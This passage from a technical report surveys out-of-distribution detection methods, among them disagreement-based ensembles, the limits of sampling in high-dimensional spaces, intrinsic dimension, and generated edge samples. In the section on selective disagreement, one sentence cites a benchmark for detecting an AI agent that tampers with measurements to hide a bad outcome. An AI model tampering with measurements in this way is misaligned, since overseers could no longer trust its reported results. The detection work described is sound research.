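| MOD-Adv | not applied | not applied | 1.155 |

MOD beat the ordinary ensemble for 26 of the 38 proteins on the strongest binders, but for only 20 of 38 on the sequences rich in G and C. This DNA task is also unusually well suited to uniform sampling because it has only about 32,000 distinct sequences, counting a sequence and its reverse complement as one. Random samples can therefore cover the whole input space, including the OOD test sequences.

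On the photographs, which are a harder test, the average improvement of 0.18 is comparable to the standard deviation between runs, which was 0.25 for the ordinary ensemble and 0.17 for MOD. With 20 runs of each, the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance. But if the scores are roughly normal, a randomly chosen MOD ensemble would still do worse than a randomly chosen ordinary one about 27% of the time.

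It is also unclear how much of that gain came from the sampled images, which look like static and don't resemble an old man's face. MOD did better than MOD-in, which suggests that the sampled images helped, but negative correlation achieved about three quarters of the same improvement using only the training images.

On nine standard UCI regression datasets, the OOD examples were those with the highest 5% of target values. MOD did better than the ordinary ensemble on six and worse on three. The largest change was on Boston house prices, from 1.591 to 0.568, with a standard deviation of 0.96 over 10 random splits. MOD-Adv had the best average rank. Like the oldest faces and the strongest binders, these OOD examples have unfamiliar target values, but their inputs may not be far from the training inputs.

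MOD did not harm in-distribution performance in most of these tests, and slightly improved it on the photographs. MOD also helped choose which data to collect. Jain and colleagues used ensembles to search for the DNA sequence that binds most strongly to a protein. In each of 30 rounds, they chose the 10 sequences with the highest predicted binding plus one standard deviation of the networks' predictions. MOD finished closer to the best possible sequence than the ordinary ensemble for 26 of the 38 proteins.

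### False labels and early stopping

Collected inputs avoid the problem of static, but they may include examples of the known classes. Țifrea and colleagues designed ensembles with regularised disagreement (ERD) for such mixtures. They imagine a hospital that gathers a week's unlabelled X-rays, most of which show known diseases while some show a new one.

ERD fine-tunes several copies of a classifier trained on the labelled data. It gives all the unlabelled inputs the same false label, but uses a different label for each copy. Suppose the known classes are digits and the unlabelled batch contains digits and letters. ERD trains one copy to label the whole batch "2" and another to label it "7". The labelled data has no letters to contradict these labels, so the copies soon disagree on the letters. For an unlabelled "5", however, the false label conflicts with many similar images correctly labelled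 "5", so each copy takes longer to fit it.

Early stopping uses this delay by ending training when accuracy on labelled validation data peaks, before the models have learned many false labels on known classes. In a test on house-number digits, with 0 to 4 as the known classes and 5 to 9 as the novel ones, the model fitted the false labels on novel digits first, and validation accuracy began to fall after seven epochs. Without early stopping, the models also disagree on in-distribution inputs, which causes false alarms.

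Țifrea and colleagues prove that, for a two-layer network, there is a suitable time to stop training if the data form well-separated clusters of similar size. At that time the network fits the correct labels on known inputs and the false labels on novel ones, but not the false labels on known inputs. The unlabelled batch can contain some known inputs, but the proof requires falsely labelled examples to be a small minority in each known cluster.

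The measure of disagreement also affects how well the models detect novel inputs. ERD averages the distance between the output distributions of each pair of models. A common alternative is to average the distributions first and compute the entropy of the result. If five models are each certain of a different class, their average has an entropy of only 1.6, whereas an ambiguous input can reach 4.6 if there are 100 classes. This may explain why, with CIFAR-100 as the known data and house numbers as the novel data, AUROC was 36% with entropy and 100% with pairwise distance.

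ERD did well on near OOD inputs. With five CIFAR-10 classes as known and the other five as novel, its AUROC was 89%, compared with 80% for an ordinary ensemble and 82% for outlier exposure. With the CIFAR-100 classes split in half, it reached 81%, compared with 78% for the ordinary ensemble. On a benchmark of medical images, it averaged 91%, compared with 85% for the best earlier method.

In the CIFAR tests, half of the unlabelled images came from the same novel classes as the test images, which the ordinary ensemble never saw. ERD also needs several examples of a novel class in the unlabelled batch and must fine-tune the models after the batch arrives, so it suits a weekly search for a spreading disease better than an immediate warning about a single strange X-ray.

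### Disagreement on every unlabelled input

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, train the models one after another, a method they call D-BAT. The first model trains normally. The second also trains on the labelled data, but pays a penalty for agreeing with the first on a separate set of OOD inputs. For two classes, with p₁ and p₂ as the probabilities that the two models give to class 1, the penalty is

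−log[p₁(1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁)p₂].

If both models give class 1 a probability of 90%, the penalty is 1.71. If the second model gives it 10% instead, the penalty falls to 0.20. If the first model gives it 50%, the penalty is the same whatever the second predicts. The penalty therefore has the most effect where the first model is confident.

D-BAT is mainly meant to find features that an ordinary model ignores. In one experiment, every training digit had a colour that identified it, and the test digits had random colours. An ordinary model relied on colour and scored 12.3%. The D-BAT model scored 90.2%, because the unlabelled images also had random colours, so training it to disagree on them pushed it towards using shape.

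Pagliardini and colleagues also tested uncertainty by training ensembles to separate images of 0 from images of 1, with the digits 2 to 9 as unlabelled inputs. The test images were blends of a 0 and a 1, including some that extrapolated beyond either digit. Ordinary ensembles were uncertain only between the two digits, while D-BAT ensembles were also uncertain beyond them, though how uncertain varied greatly between runs.

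In another test, D-BAT trained models on five CIFAR-10 classes and made them disagree on images from the other five. The test images came from CIFAR-100. Ordinary ensembles gave many of these images a confidence above 90%, whereas D-BAT's confidence was mostly below 70%. D-BAT's accuracy on the five training classes was 91.2%, compared with 92% for the ordinary ensemble. The test images were new to the models but resembled the ones used for disagreement, since both sets were small photographs of objects.

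Pagliardini and colleagues managed to generate the unlabelled inputs only in a two-dimensional example, by searching near training points for places where the models disagreed. They report that this fails for deep networks with high-dimensional inputs, because a tiny change to an input is usually enough to produce disagreement. Even with collected inputs, if the second model can easily tell the OOD set from the training set, it can disagree on the OOD set without learning any new feature of the classes.

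If the unlabelled set contains in-distribution inputs that the first model classifies correctly, the second model can disagree on them only by being wrong. Pagliardini and colleagues therefore reduce the weight of the penalty for agreement. For tumour images from different hospitals, where the unlabelled images closely resembled the training images, the best weight was one millionth.

### Independent predictions instead of opposite ones

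Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) require less disagreement in *Diversify and Disambiguate*. Their method, DivDis, trains one network with several output heads and makes the heads' predictions statistically independent on unlabelled inputs by minimising their mutual information, which measures how much one head's prediction reveals about another's. A further term keeps each head's class proportions realistic, so a head cannot achieve independence by always giving the same answer.

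Suppose the training photographs show cows on grass and camels on sand. One head can learn to recognise the animal and another the background. The heads agree on a cow on grass but disagree on a cow on sand, and a few labelled examples of such disagreements show which head to keep. On a similar task with birds and backgrounds, DivDis correctly classified 82.4% of the images in the hardest group, compared with 34.8% for an ordinary ensemble. Choosing the better member of the ordinary ensemble in the same way raised its score only to 36.0%.

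The two research teams disagree about how to measure diversity. Pagliardini and colleagues object that DivDis penalises two models as much for always contradicting each other as for always agreeing, because mutual information is equally high in both cases. Lee, Yao and Finn consider this correct, because a model and its exact opposite rely on the same features.

An independent comparison suggests that how well each method works depends on the unlabelled data. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) varied how often a misleading feature matched the correct label on the unlabelled inputs. In the animal example, that is the share of photographs with the expected background. D-BAT did best when the share was zero, and DivDis did best when it was half. Away from these values, accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points. Both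 methods approached chance as the share approached 100%, because the unlabelled photographs then resembled the training data and did not help the models separate animal from background. Using more than two models did not meaningfully improve the results.

DivDis therefore tolerates familiar combinations better than D-BAT, but it is less suited to flagging unfamiliar inputs. With two equally common classes, two independent heads agree on half of the unlabelled inputs, so they fail to flag that half even if all the inputs are novel.

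### Disagreement only on selected inputs

*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) applies the disagreement term only to the unlabelled inputs on which the heads already differ most. The developer sets a lower bound on the share of inputs where the underlying features should disagree. With a batch of 100, two heads and a bound of 10%, ACE picks the five inputs most likely to get a 0 from the first head and a 1 from the second, and the five most likely to get the reverse. It then trains the heads to be more confident in those conflicting answers. The share rises gradually from zero during training.

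Familiar inputs do little harm if the bound is no higher than the true share of conflicts. Across six image and text datasets, ACE with a bound of 10% did best when the true share was 10%. With a bound of 50%, it did best when the share was 50% or more, but poorly when the share was lower. Daniels and colleagues suggest raising the bound until the validation loss worsens noticeably, though they already knew the test results when they chose their threshold. They also acknowledge that the heads can disagree about features unrelated to the task.

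These experiments mainly test whether the heads learn useful features, not whether their disagreement measures uncertainty well. ACE was also tested on a task closer to detection, finding cases in which an AI agent has tampered with measurements to hide a bad outcome. About 10% of the apparently good outcomes in the untrusted data were fake, so a bound of 10% was suitable. On one of two benchmarks, ACE came within one percentage point of the best method's AUROC. On the other, it beat the simpler baselines but not the best method.

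### Disagreement without a separate OOD set

*Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues, 2024) introduces SED, which applies D-BAT's penalty to the labelled training examples instead of outside inputs and gives hard examples more weight. Each example's weight is the ensemble's loss on it divided by the square of the batch's average loss. If the average is 0.5, an example with a loss of 2 gets a weight of 8, and one with a loss of 0.05 gets 0.2. The weights are small early in training, when the average loss is high and the ensemble's losses are not yet a reliable guide to which examples are hard.

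To make the method practical for ImageNet, Rubinstein and colleagues compare only one random pair of models per batch and train only the last two layers of each. To compute their OOD score, they take the highest probability any model gives to each class and add these up over the classes. Apart from a constant factor, the score is 1 if all five models give identical predictions and 5 if each is certain of a different class.

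With this score, SED detected images from OpenImages, a large photograph collection, with an AUROC of 94.1%. An ordinary ensemble with varied training settings reached 92.3% using its averaged confidence. But D-BAT reached 93.9% with the same score and a separate set of unlabelled images, so most of the gain did not require SED's training method. SED's advantage was clearer on slightly corrupted ImageNet images, where it reached 68.1% and D-BAT reached 59.9%.

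However, the ensemble that best detected corruption had an accuracy of only 1.0% on ordinary ImageNet images. The disagreement term can target any in-distribution example, and this ensemble's five models gave five different answers even to those images. The ensemble that best detected OpenImages kept an accuracy of 82.9%, compared with 85.5% for an ordinary ensemble.

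## Why samples cannot fill a high-dimensional space

All of these methods control a model's predictions at the unlabelled inputs in its training set and, less reliably, near them. Their success therefore depends on coverage, meaning how much of the space of possible unfamiliar inputs lies close to one of those unlabelled inputs. Good coverage takes few samples in two dimensions, but the number required grows exponentially with the dimension.

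### Two boxes

Lee and colleagues demonstrated the problem with two-dimensional inputs, each coordinate between −50 and 50. The labelled data formed two clouds, one per class. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 500 units to separate the classes, using the confidence loss and 100 auxiliary points from outside the clouds.

When the auxiliary points came from the whole square, the network stayed overconfident near the clouds. When they came from the smaller square [−20, 20]², it was confident on the clouds and uncertain in the rest of the large square.

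The method fails because the points are too sparse. With 100 points in the large square, there is one for every 100 square units, so on average only one lies within 5.6 units of any given place. In the small square, that distance is 2.3 units. In a similar experiment, Vernekar and colleagues count anything more than 3 units from the centre of its class as OOD. In the large square, the nearest auxiliary point is often well outside that limit.

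In two dimensions, adding more points solves the problem. The large square needs 625 points to match the density of the small one. When Vernekar and colleagues drew auxiliary points uniformly from the large square, both the confidence loss and a reject class separated the clouds from everything else.

This remedy soon becomes impossible in higher dimensions. The small square is 40% as wide as the large one, so 0.4², or 16%, of the points drawn from the large square fall inside it. In d dimensions the share is 0.4^d, which is about 1 in 9,500 for d = 10 and about 10^(−40) for d = 100. Lee and colleagues say that covering the entire space might take an almost infinite number of samples.

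Sampling only from the smaller box doesn't avoid the problem either. Its 100 points amount to one per cell of a 10-by-10 grid. Keeping one point per cell in d dimensions takes 10^d points, or ten billion when d = 10.

### The gaps between samples

Random points leave some places emptier than others, so a more careful arrangement might seem to help. A volume argument shows how little it can achieve. Take a cube with sides of length 1, and let r be the largest gap, the distance from the worst-served place in the cube to its nearest sample. Balls of radius r around all N samples must then cover the whole cube. If v is the volume of a ball of radius 1, this requires N·v·r^d ≥ 1, so

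r ≥ (N·v)^(−1/d).

Reznikov and Saff (2015) prove in *The covering radius of randomly distributed points on a manifold* that the largest gap left by N random points in d dimensions is expected to be only about (log N)^(1/d) times the smallest achievable. *Points on manifolds with asymptotically optimal covering radius* (2016) discusses arrangements that avoid this factor. Halving the largest gap takes roughly 2^d times as many points with either kind of sample.

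The table applies these formulas to a cube with sides of length 1. The last row corresponds to a 32×32 colour image, which has three values per pixel.

| Dimensions | Points in a grid of spacing 0.1 | Largest gap with a million samples, at best | Typical distance between two random points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 0.0006 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 10^10 | 0.23 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 10^100 | 2.2 | 4.1 |
| 3,072 | 10^3,072 | 13.4 | 22.6 |

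For any set of a million images, some possible image is at least 13.4 units from all of them, which is more than half the distance between two random images. Using a trillion images would lower this 13.4-unit bound by less than half a percent.

### The best worst case is still bad

MOD, the ensemble method of Jain and colleagues, nevertheless draws its auxiliary inputs uniformly from the whole input range. They justify this with a theorem about a developer who has no idea what unfamiliar inputs will look like. The developer chooses a distribution Q for the auxiliary inputs, and an adversary then chooses the distribution P of the unfamiliar inputs. The mismatch between them is KL(P ‖ Q). Among all choices of Q, the uniform distribution has the smallest worst-case mismatch. For N possible inputs, the proof has three steps:

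1. If P puts all its probability on a single input x, the mismatch is −log Q(x).
2. Under a uniform Q, every input has probability 1/N, so this mismatch is log N. No other P is worse, because the mismatch with a uniform Q is log N minus the entropy of P, and entropy is never negative.
3. Any other Q gives some input a probability below 1/N. The adversary can put all of P on that input, which makes the mismatch larger than log N.

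Jain and colleagues say that a similar proof works for continuous inputs if the densities are bounded.

The guarantee's practical value depends on how large log N is. For the roughly 32,000 DNA sequences in the MOD experiments, log N is about 10 nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms), and a few hundred thousand uniform draws will usually produce every sequence.

A 32×32 colour image has 3,072 values with 256 levels each, so log N is 3,072 × log 256, or about 17,000 nats. Under uniform sampling, any given image appears about once in 10^7,398 draws. Uniform sampling is still the best choice against this adversary, but its guarantee is too weak to be useful in practice.

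The theorem also gives developers little reason to avoid auxiliary inputs other than uniform noise. Suppose that half of the auxiliary inputs are uniform noise and half are photographs. Every possible image then has at least half the probability it had under uniform noise alone, so the worst-case mismatch of 17,000 nats rises by at most log 2, or 0.7 nats. If the unfamiliar inputs follow the same distribution as the photographs, the total mismatch is at most 0.7 nats.

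### Samples too far away to help

A model can also learn to reject every auxiliary input without learning where it should stop being confident, because uniform samples in high dimensions are usually so far from the data that almost any boundary separates the two.

Suppose that each of two equally common classes is a Gaussian cloud with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, inside a ten-dimensional box 100 units wide. Among 50,000 examples of one class, only about one will lie more than 6.3 units from the class's centre. Among a million uniform auxiliary points, only about one will lie within 23 units of that centre. The network can therefore switch from confident to uncertain at 7 units or at 20 with almost no change in its training loss. A million points are too few to determine where the switch should happen. With unlimited auxiliary points, the confidence loss would determine it,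 because the densities of the class and the auxiliary points are equal about 8.5 units from the centre.

*LUNAR* (2021), which detects outliers from their distances to neighbouring points, uses uniform samples but calls many of them "ineffective for learning the decision boundary". It therefore also uses copies of real examples with noise added to some of their features. *Generating Artificial Outliers in the Absence of Genuine Ones* (Steinbuss and Böhm, 2020) adds that a distant outlier might even pull the boundary away from the data.

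They compared 11 ways of generating outliers on 16 datasets with 5 to 166 columns. They used the outliers from each method to train support vector machines, classifiers that look for a wide margin between groups. The score was the correlation between predicted and true labels, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, averaged over tests on real and generated outliers.

| How the training outliers were made | Mean score |
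|---|---|
| Drawn from a rough estimate of the data's own density | 0.47 |
| Uniform in a box around the data | 0.26 |
| Uniform, but spread more evenly than chance | 0.26 |
| Drawn from the far tails of each column | 0.11 |
| Real examples plus a little uniform noise | 0.11 |

Spreading the uniform samples more evenly did not help. This fits the volume argument, which implies that any improvement would be small. As the number of columns rose, the score for uniform outliers fell more steeply than any other method's, while the score for outliers drawn from the estimated density rose slightly.

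But generated examples can stay near the data and still fail, as the noised examples in the last row did. Steinbuss and Böhm suggest that these examples may have been too close to the data or surrounded it unevenly. Generating outliers near the data also assumes that real outliers will appear there, which they acknowledge sacrifices some generality.

Uniform samples are also misleading as test data. Detectors scored 0.65 on average against uniform outliers but only 0.21 against the real outliers in the same datasets, so a good result on uniform samples is weak evidence that a detector will catch real novelties. Similarly, Lee and colleagues found noise less useful than realistic images as an auxiliary set for image classifiers.

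### Where uniform sampling works

Despite these calculations, uniform sampling has worked beyond a few dimensions in some practical tests. In *Interpretable, Multidimensional, Multimodal Anomaly Detection with Negative Sampling*, Sipple (2020) trained classifiers to separate sensor readings and other tabular data from uniform samples. On five of six datasets, which had between 4 and 36 columns, the method matched or beat four other detectors.

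The method worked best with 30 to 60 uniform samples per real example, and this ratio did not appear to grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. On artificial data with 4, 8, 16 and 32 dimensions, the classifiers continued to outperform the other detectors. Google then piloted the method to monitor more than 15,000 power and climate-control devices in 145 office buildings, with each device reporting 4 to 20 measurements. More than 44% of the flagged devices led to a call to technical support.

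Sipple attributes the success to the same high-dimensional geometry that limits the method. The classifier treats every uniform sample as an anomaly, so a sample that lands among normal readings gets the wrong label. Such errors become rare as the number of dimensions grows, because normal readings occupy an exponentially shrinking share of the box. However, fewer samples then land near the edge of the normal region, where they would be most informative.

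The classifier must therefore generalise to the regions that the samples miss. The figure of 10^d points applies if the right answer could change from one grid cell to the next. If the boundary is a flat surface, it has only about d adjustable numbers, and a modest sample can determine them. Sipple's best networks were wide and shallow and used heavy dropout, which switches off random units during training and tends to discourage intricate boundaries. A simple boundary may suit a thermostat whose readings stay within a few compact regions, but it may not suit photographs. Impossibility theorems show that a method must assume something about the data or the novelties.

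Other work also points to a practical limit of tens of dimensions. *One-Class Classification* (2013), a review, describes experiments by Tax and Duin in which drawing outliers uniformly from a sphere around the data was feasible for up to 30 dimensions. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) explains more generally that a classifier that separates data from uniform samples eventually identifies the regions where the data's density exceeds a chosen level. This is a reason to expect the method to work, but the guarantee is asymptotic, so it doesn't establish how many samples a high-dimensional problem needs.

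### When every distance looks the same

Distance becomes less informative in high dimensions. The squared distance between two points is a sum over all their coordinates. If the coordinates vary independently, large and small differences average out, and every pair of points is about equally far apart. Two 32×32 colour images of random static are on average about 22.6 units apart, with a standard deviation of 0.24. MOD-R, the variant of MOD that gives more weight to samples far from the training data, would give such images almost equal weights.

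Ghosal, Sun and Li (2024), in *How to Overcome Curse-of-Dimensionality for Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, illustrate the effect with 50,000 random points in a cube with 2,048 dimensions and sides of length 1. A smaller cube that contains 10 of these points on average must have sides of length 0.996, so a point's neighbourhood spans almost the full width of the space in every dimension. In two dimensions, the sides would be 0.014 long.

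Distance from the centre has the same weakness. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) considers a broad family of distributions whose coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance. In d dimensions, nearly all points from any of these distributions lie about √d from the centre. A detector that uses only this distance can therefore fail to separate two quite different distributions.

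Ghosal and colleagues study detectors that flag an input if it is far from its k-th nearest training example in feature space, the space of a network's internal representations. These detectors estimate the data's density from that distance. With N training examples and m features, the theorem limits how much the estimate can understate the true density gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. The limit is proportional to

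(k/N)^(1/m) + k^(−1/2).

For k = 10 and N = 50,000, the first term is 0.01 with two features, 0.43 with ten and 0.92 with a hundred. Once m is large, more training data barely reduces this term. The theorem gives only an upper limit on the error, so a large value makes the guarantee weak but does not mean that detection must fail.

One remedy is to use fewer features at a time. During training, the classifier computes each class's score from only the s features that contribute most to it, so the network learns to rely on a small, relevant subset. The dog class might use features for tails and noses, and the laptop class might use features for keyboards and screens. At test time, the detector measures distances between the resulting representations.

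With CIFAR-100 as the known data and the positive class, FPR95 fell from 47.2% to 31.3% and AUROC rose from 85.3% to 90.8%, with no loss of classification accuracy. An intermediate number of features worked best. Using too few loses information that separates familiar from unfamiliar images.

Restricting the features helped a great deal, as distance concentration theory predicts. But the ordinary nearest-neighbour detector, which used all the features, already performed far better than chance, so distances between real images evidently remain informative. A likely reason is that the images' features do not vary independently.

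### The dimension of the data

The main reply to the volume argument also starts from the observation that almost every point in the cube of possible images is static that no camera will ever produce. Real images vary in far fewer ways, such as the position of an object, its shape and the lighting. The intrinsic dimension of data is the number of independent directions in which they vary. If unfamiliar inputs also have a low intrinsic dimension, auxiliary inputs need to cover only the part of the space where those unfamiliar inputs occur.

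Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, estimated this number for common datasets from the distances between neighbouring images. On a flat sheet, doubling the radius around a point takes in about four times as many neighbours, and in m dimensions it takes in 2^m times as many. If Tⱼ is the distance from an image to its j-th nearest neighbour, the local estimate is

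m = [ (1/(k − 1)) Σⱼ log(Tₖ/Tⱼ) ]^(−1),

where j runs from 1 to k − 1. With k = 2, for example, a nearest neighbour at half the distance of the second gives an estimate of 1.4, and one at 90% of that distance gives 9.5. Similar distances are therefore a sign of high dimension. Pope and colleagues combined the local estimates by averaging their inverses over the dataset.

Reznikov and Saff show why a low intrinsic dimension would help. When samples are spread over a smooth surface, the largest gap depends on the dimension of the surface, not the dimension of the surrounding space. The last column of the table shows how many times more samples it takes to halve the gap, based on this result.

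| Dataset | Values per image | Estimated intrinsic dimension | Increase in samples that halves the largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 7 to 13 | 128 to 8,192 times |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 13 to 26 | 8,192 to 67 million times |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 26 to 43 | 67 million to 9 trillion times |

These factors are tiny compared with 2^3,072, the factor for the full space of small colour images, but most are still too large for any practical auxiliary set. Low intrinsic dimension therefore makes the coverage problem much less severe but does not solve it.

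The estimates are also uncertain. They nearly double for some datasets as k increases from 3 to 20, and they assume that the data's density is constant within each small neighbourhood. Pope and colleagues tested the method on artificial dog pictures from an image generator with only 10 free inputs, and the estimates were about 10. But Pope and colleagues acknowledge that real photographs may not satisfy the same assumptions.

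A newer way to estimate the surface's dimension uses diffusion models, image generators that learn to remove noise. Leung, Hosseinzadeh and Loaiza-Ganem (2025), in *On Convolutions, Intrinsic Dimension, and Diffusion Models*, discuss an estimator that measures how the model's log density changes as noise increases. Noise spreads the data out in every direction off the surface, so the density falls faster when the surface has fewer dimensions. Such estimates can also help to detect outliers. The original proof that the estimator is correct assumed a flat surface, which Leung and colleagues call highly unrealistic.

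More direct evidence that intrinsic dimension affects learning comes from Pope and colleagues, who trained networks to distinguish two breeds of dog in generated pictures. Raising the intrinsic dimension from 16 to 128 increased the number of examples needed for a given error rate. Enlarging the pictures from 16 to 256 pixels across, with the intrinsic dimension fixed, had little or no effect. Real datasets with higher intrinsic dimension also tended to need more examples. These experiments measured accuracy on familiar classes, not whether a model becomes uncertain about unfamiliar ones.

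That difference weakens the reply, because the estimates describe the images in a dataset, while auxiliary inputs must cover the images missing from it. Photographs of other objects may vary in additional ways, and some unfamiliar inputs have no low-dimensional structure at all. Pope and colleagues raised the dimension of real datasets by adding random noise to the images, and a faulty camera sensor could do the same.

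Low intrinsic dimension also does not make uniform sampling over pixels effective. A surface with fewer dimensions than the space around it has zero volume, so a uniform sample has zero probability of landing exactly on it. Developers can benefit from low intrinsic dimension only if their auxiliary inputs lie on or near the surface where unfamiliar inputs occur, as collected photographs or the output of a good generator might. The inputs must also come from the right part of that surface. Using images of house numbers as auxiliary inputs did not help a CIFAR-10 classifier detect other natural images, which Lee and colleagues attribute to poor coverage.

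## Sampling near the edge of the data, and whether the uncertainty spreads outwards

If auxiliary inputs cannot fill the space of unfamiliar inputs, developers can concentrate them just outside the training data and hope that a model that learns to be uncertain there will stay uncertain farther out. Lee and colleagues offer the intuition that the effect of the boundary "might propagate to the entire out-of-distribution space". Hafner and colleagues make the stronger hypothesis that uncertainty near the boundary is enough in practice, because its effect "will propagate to the entire OOD space". They support this with the work of Lee and colleagues and their own experiments, which used either one or eight input variables.

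If the hypothesis holds, far fewer points are needed. For a Gaussian cloud with a standard deviation of 1 in a ten-dimensional box 100 units wide, placing one point in every cell of width 1 takes 10^20 points. A sphere of radius 6.3 encloses nearly the whole cloud, and covering its surface at the same spacing takes about 400 million. That number still grows exponentially with the dimension, so the hypothesis doesn't remove the coverage problem.

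### A generator that aims for the edge

Lee and colleagues produce edge samples with a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a discriminator estimates the probability D(x) that an input is real. They add a term that depends on the classifier, so the generator minimises

β · E_G[KL(U ‖ q(x))] + E_G[log(1 − D(x))].

E_G is the average over generated inputs, and β is the weight of the KL penalty from the confidence loss.

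- The **uncertainty term**, with the KL divergence, is small where the classifier is unsure. It pushes samples away from inputs that the classifier assigns confidently to a class.
- The **realism term**, with the discriminator, is low where a sample could pass for real data. It pulls samples towards the data.

The table shows how the two terms combine for a digit classifier when β = 1. The values of D(x) and the uncertainty term are made up for illustration.

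| Generated image | D(x) | Realism term | Uncertainty term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A neat "2" | 90% | −2.3 | 3.9 | 1.6 |
| A digit-like shape that fits no class | 40% | −0.5 | 0.1 | −0.4 |
| Static | 0.1% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The digit-like shape has the lowest sum, so the generator learns to produce images of that kind.

The last row assumes that the classifier is already unsure about static. Lee and colleagues use the classifier in place of a density estimate, treating inputs with confident predictions as common and inputs with uncertain predictions as rare. But a ReLU classifier can be very confident far from its data. The uncertainty term is large there, so the generator avoids the region, and the classifier is never trained on the samples that would correct its mistake.

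Training alternates between the discriminator, the generator and the classifier, which applies the confidence loss to the generated images. The discriminator's step raises the objective, which invalidates Lee and colleagues' argument that the procedure must converge because every step lowers it.

The results were still good. The table shows the share of unfamiliar images that the detector caught when it accepted 95% of the known ones.

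| Known data | Unfamiliar images | Ordinary training | With the GAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | CIFAR-10 | 47.4% | 90.1% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | Tiny ImageNet | 49.0% | 99.0% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | LSUN scenes | 46.3% | 98.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers (SVHN) | 13.7% | 25.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | 13.6% | 35.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN scenes | 14.0% | 39.1% |

Accuracy on the known classes hardly changed. For CIFAR-10, the generated images also worked better as auxiliary inputs than real images of house numbers. The detector caught only about 10% of Tiny ImageNet and LSUN images when trained with the house numbers, and still less than 40% of each when trained with the GAN.

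These figures are probably somewhat optimistic. The generator learned only from in-distribution images, but Lee and colleagues tuned the settings on 1,000 images from each unfamiliar dataset and reported the best test result. The method is also hard to transfer. Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, used the published code but could not get an acceptable error rate with a ResNet, a more modern architecture than the one Lee and colleagues used.

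### A test in the plane

Vernekar and colleagues tested the hypothesis in two dimensions. Their labelled data were two Gaussian clouds with a standard deviation of 1, centred at (−10, 0) and (10, 0). They placed auxiliary points close around the clouds, trained a network with the confidence loss, and tested it on points from the whole square [−50, 50]².

The uncertainty did not spread outwards. The network was highly confident about many points far from both clouds, so its confidence could not separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs. Changing the number of hidden units or input dimensions gave similar results. So did replacing ReLU with the sigmoid function, which levels off for large inputs, though the network was then highly confident about fewer distant points. The square is bounded, so the failure doesn't depend on moving inputs towards infinity.

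A network trained on the same auxiliary points, but with a reject class instead of the confidence loss, correctly assigned the distant test points to the reject class.

The one-dimensional network from the start of this report suggests why. Its scores are straight lines beyond x = 3. The confidence loss with one auxiliary input at x = 10 makes the scores for "0" and "1" equal there, but lines that cross at x = 10 separate again beyond it, so the network is confident at x = 20. A reject score only has to be the highest at x = 10. Since it must be lower than the score for "0" at x = 3, it has to rise more steeply than the line for "0", and its lead keeps growing beyond x = 10.

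A larger network's decision boundary can bend again farther from the data, and in a high-dimensional space some directions may have no auxiliary points. Vernekar and colleagues therefore say they cannot guarantee that the reject class will extend outwards from the data.

Lee and colleagues had found that the reject class did worse than the confidence loss. With CIFAR-10 as the known data and house numbers as the auxiliary set, its AUROC on Tiny ImageNet was 5.2%, against 31.8% for the confidence loss. They blame overfitting to the auxiliary set. Vernekar and colleagues suspect that the auxiliary samples followed the edge of the data poorly. Both explanations could be right, since house numbers don't surround CIFAR-10's photographs and both losses did worse than chance in that test.

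### Gaps along the edge

Even with a reject class, the auxiliary samples have to surround the data. Lee and colleagues showed a two-dimensional example in which their generator's samples surrounded the data, but they had first trained the classifier on random points outside the data clusters. Vernekar and colleagues object that this classifier already contained the information the generator was supposed to find.

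They therefore trained the generator and classifier together from scratch. After much tuning, the samples ended up close to the clouds, but they left parts of the edge uncovered and were too similar to improve detection. This happened because the loss scores each sample separately, so a generator can achieve a low loss by putting many samples in the same good place. Vernekar and colleagues expect the problem to be worse in higher dimensions.

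Lee and colleagues tried adding a penalty for similarity between generated images. For CIFAR-10, this raised the share of LSUN scenes detected from 39.1% to 49.1%, but lowered the share of house numbers detected from 25.4% to 13.2%. They made the penalty optional because it complicated training for gains they considered marginal.

### Leaving the surface or moving along it

*Out-of-distribution Detection in Classifiers via Generation* (Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues, 2019) replaced the GAN with a more systematic way to surround the data. The method relies on the assumption that images lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. If the known data form a patch on that surface, an unfamiliar input can lie off the surface, or on it but beyond the patch's edge. The method generates outliers of both kinds from the short codes of a variational autoencoder.

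To move an image x off the surface:

1. Encode x as a code z.
2. Calculate how a small change in each coordinate of z would change the decoded image. These changes are the columns of a matrix called the Jacobian, and they point along the surface.
3. Choose a random direction v of length 1 that is perpendicular to all of them, and set x̃ = x + βv, with β drawn at random between 0.1 and 1. This β is a distance, unlike the weight in the GAN loss.

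To move along the surface, the method fits a Gaussian to each class's codes and finds the distance from its centre within which 95% of the training examples lie. It then draws random codes at exactly that distance and decodes them to produce outliers. About 5% of the real training examples lie farther out than these outliers, so the two groups overlap somewhat.

For images of digits, the samples that left the surface differed from real images mainly in the background, and the samples that moved along it differed in the strokes. Vernekar and colleagues used both kinds to train a reject class. The next table shows the share of unfamiliar images that each detector wrongly accepted while accepting 95% of the familiar ones. "GAN" is the method of Lee and colleagues.

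| Known data | Unfamiliar inputs | Ordinary training | GAN | Surface method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Letters | 28.0% | 31.0% | 1.6% |
| Digits | Clothing | 1.6% | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| Clothing | Digits | 84.5% | 87.4% | 4.1% |
| Clothing | Random points on a large sphere | 97.2% | 99.3% | 0.6% |
| Five types of clothing | The other five types | 73.5% | 55.8% | 19.7% |
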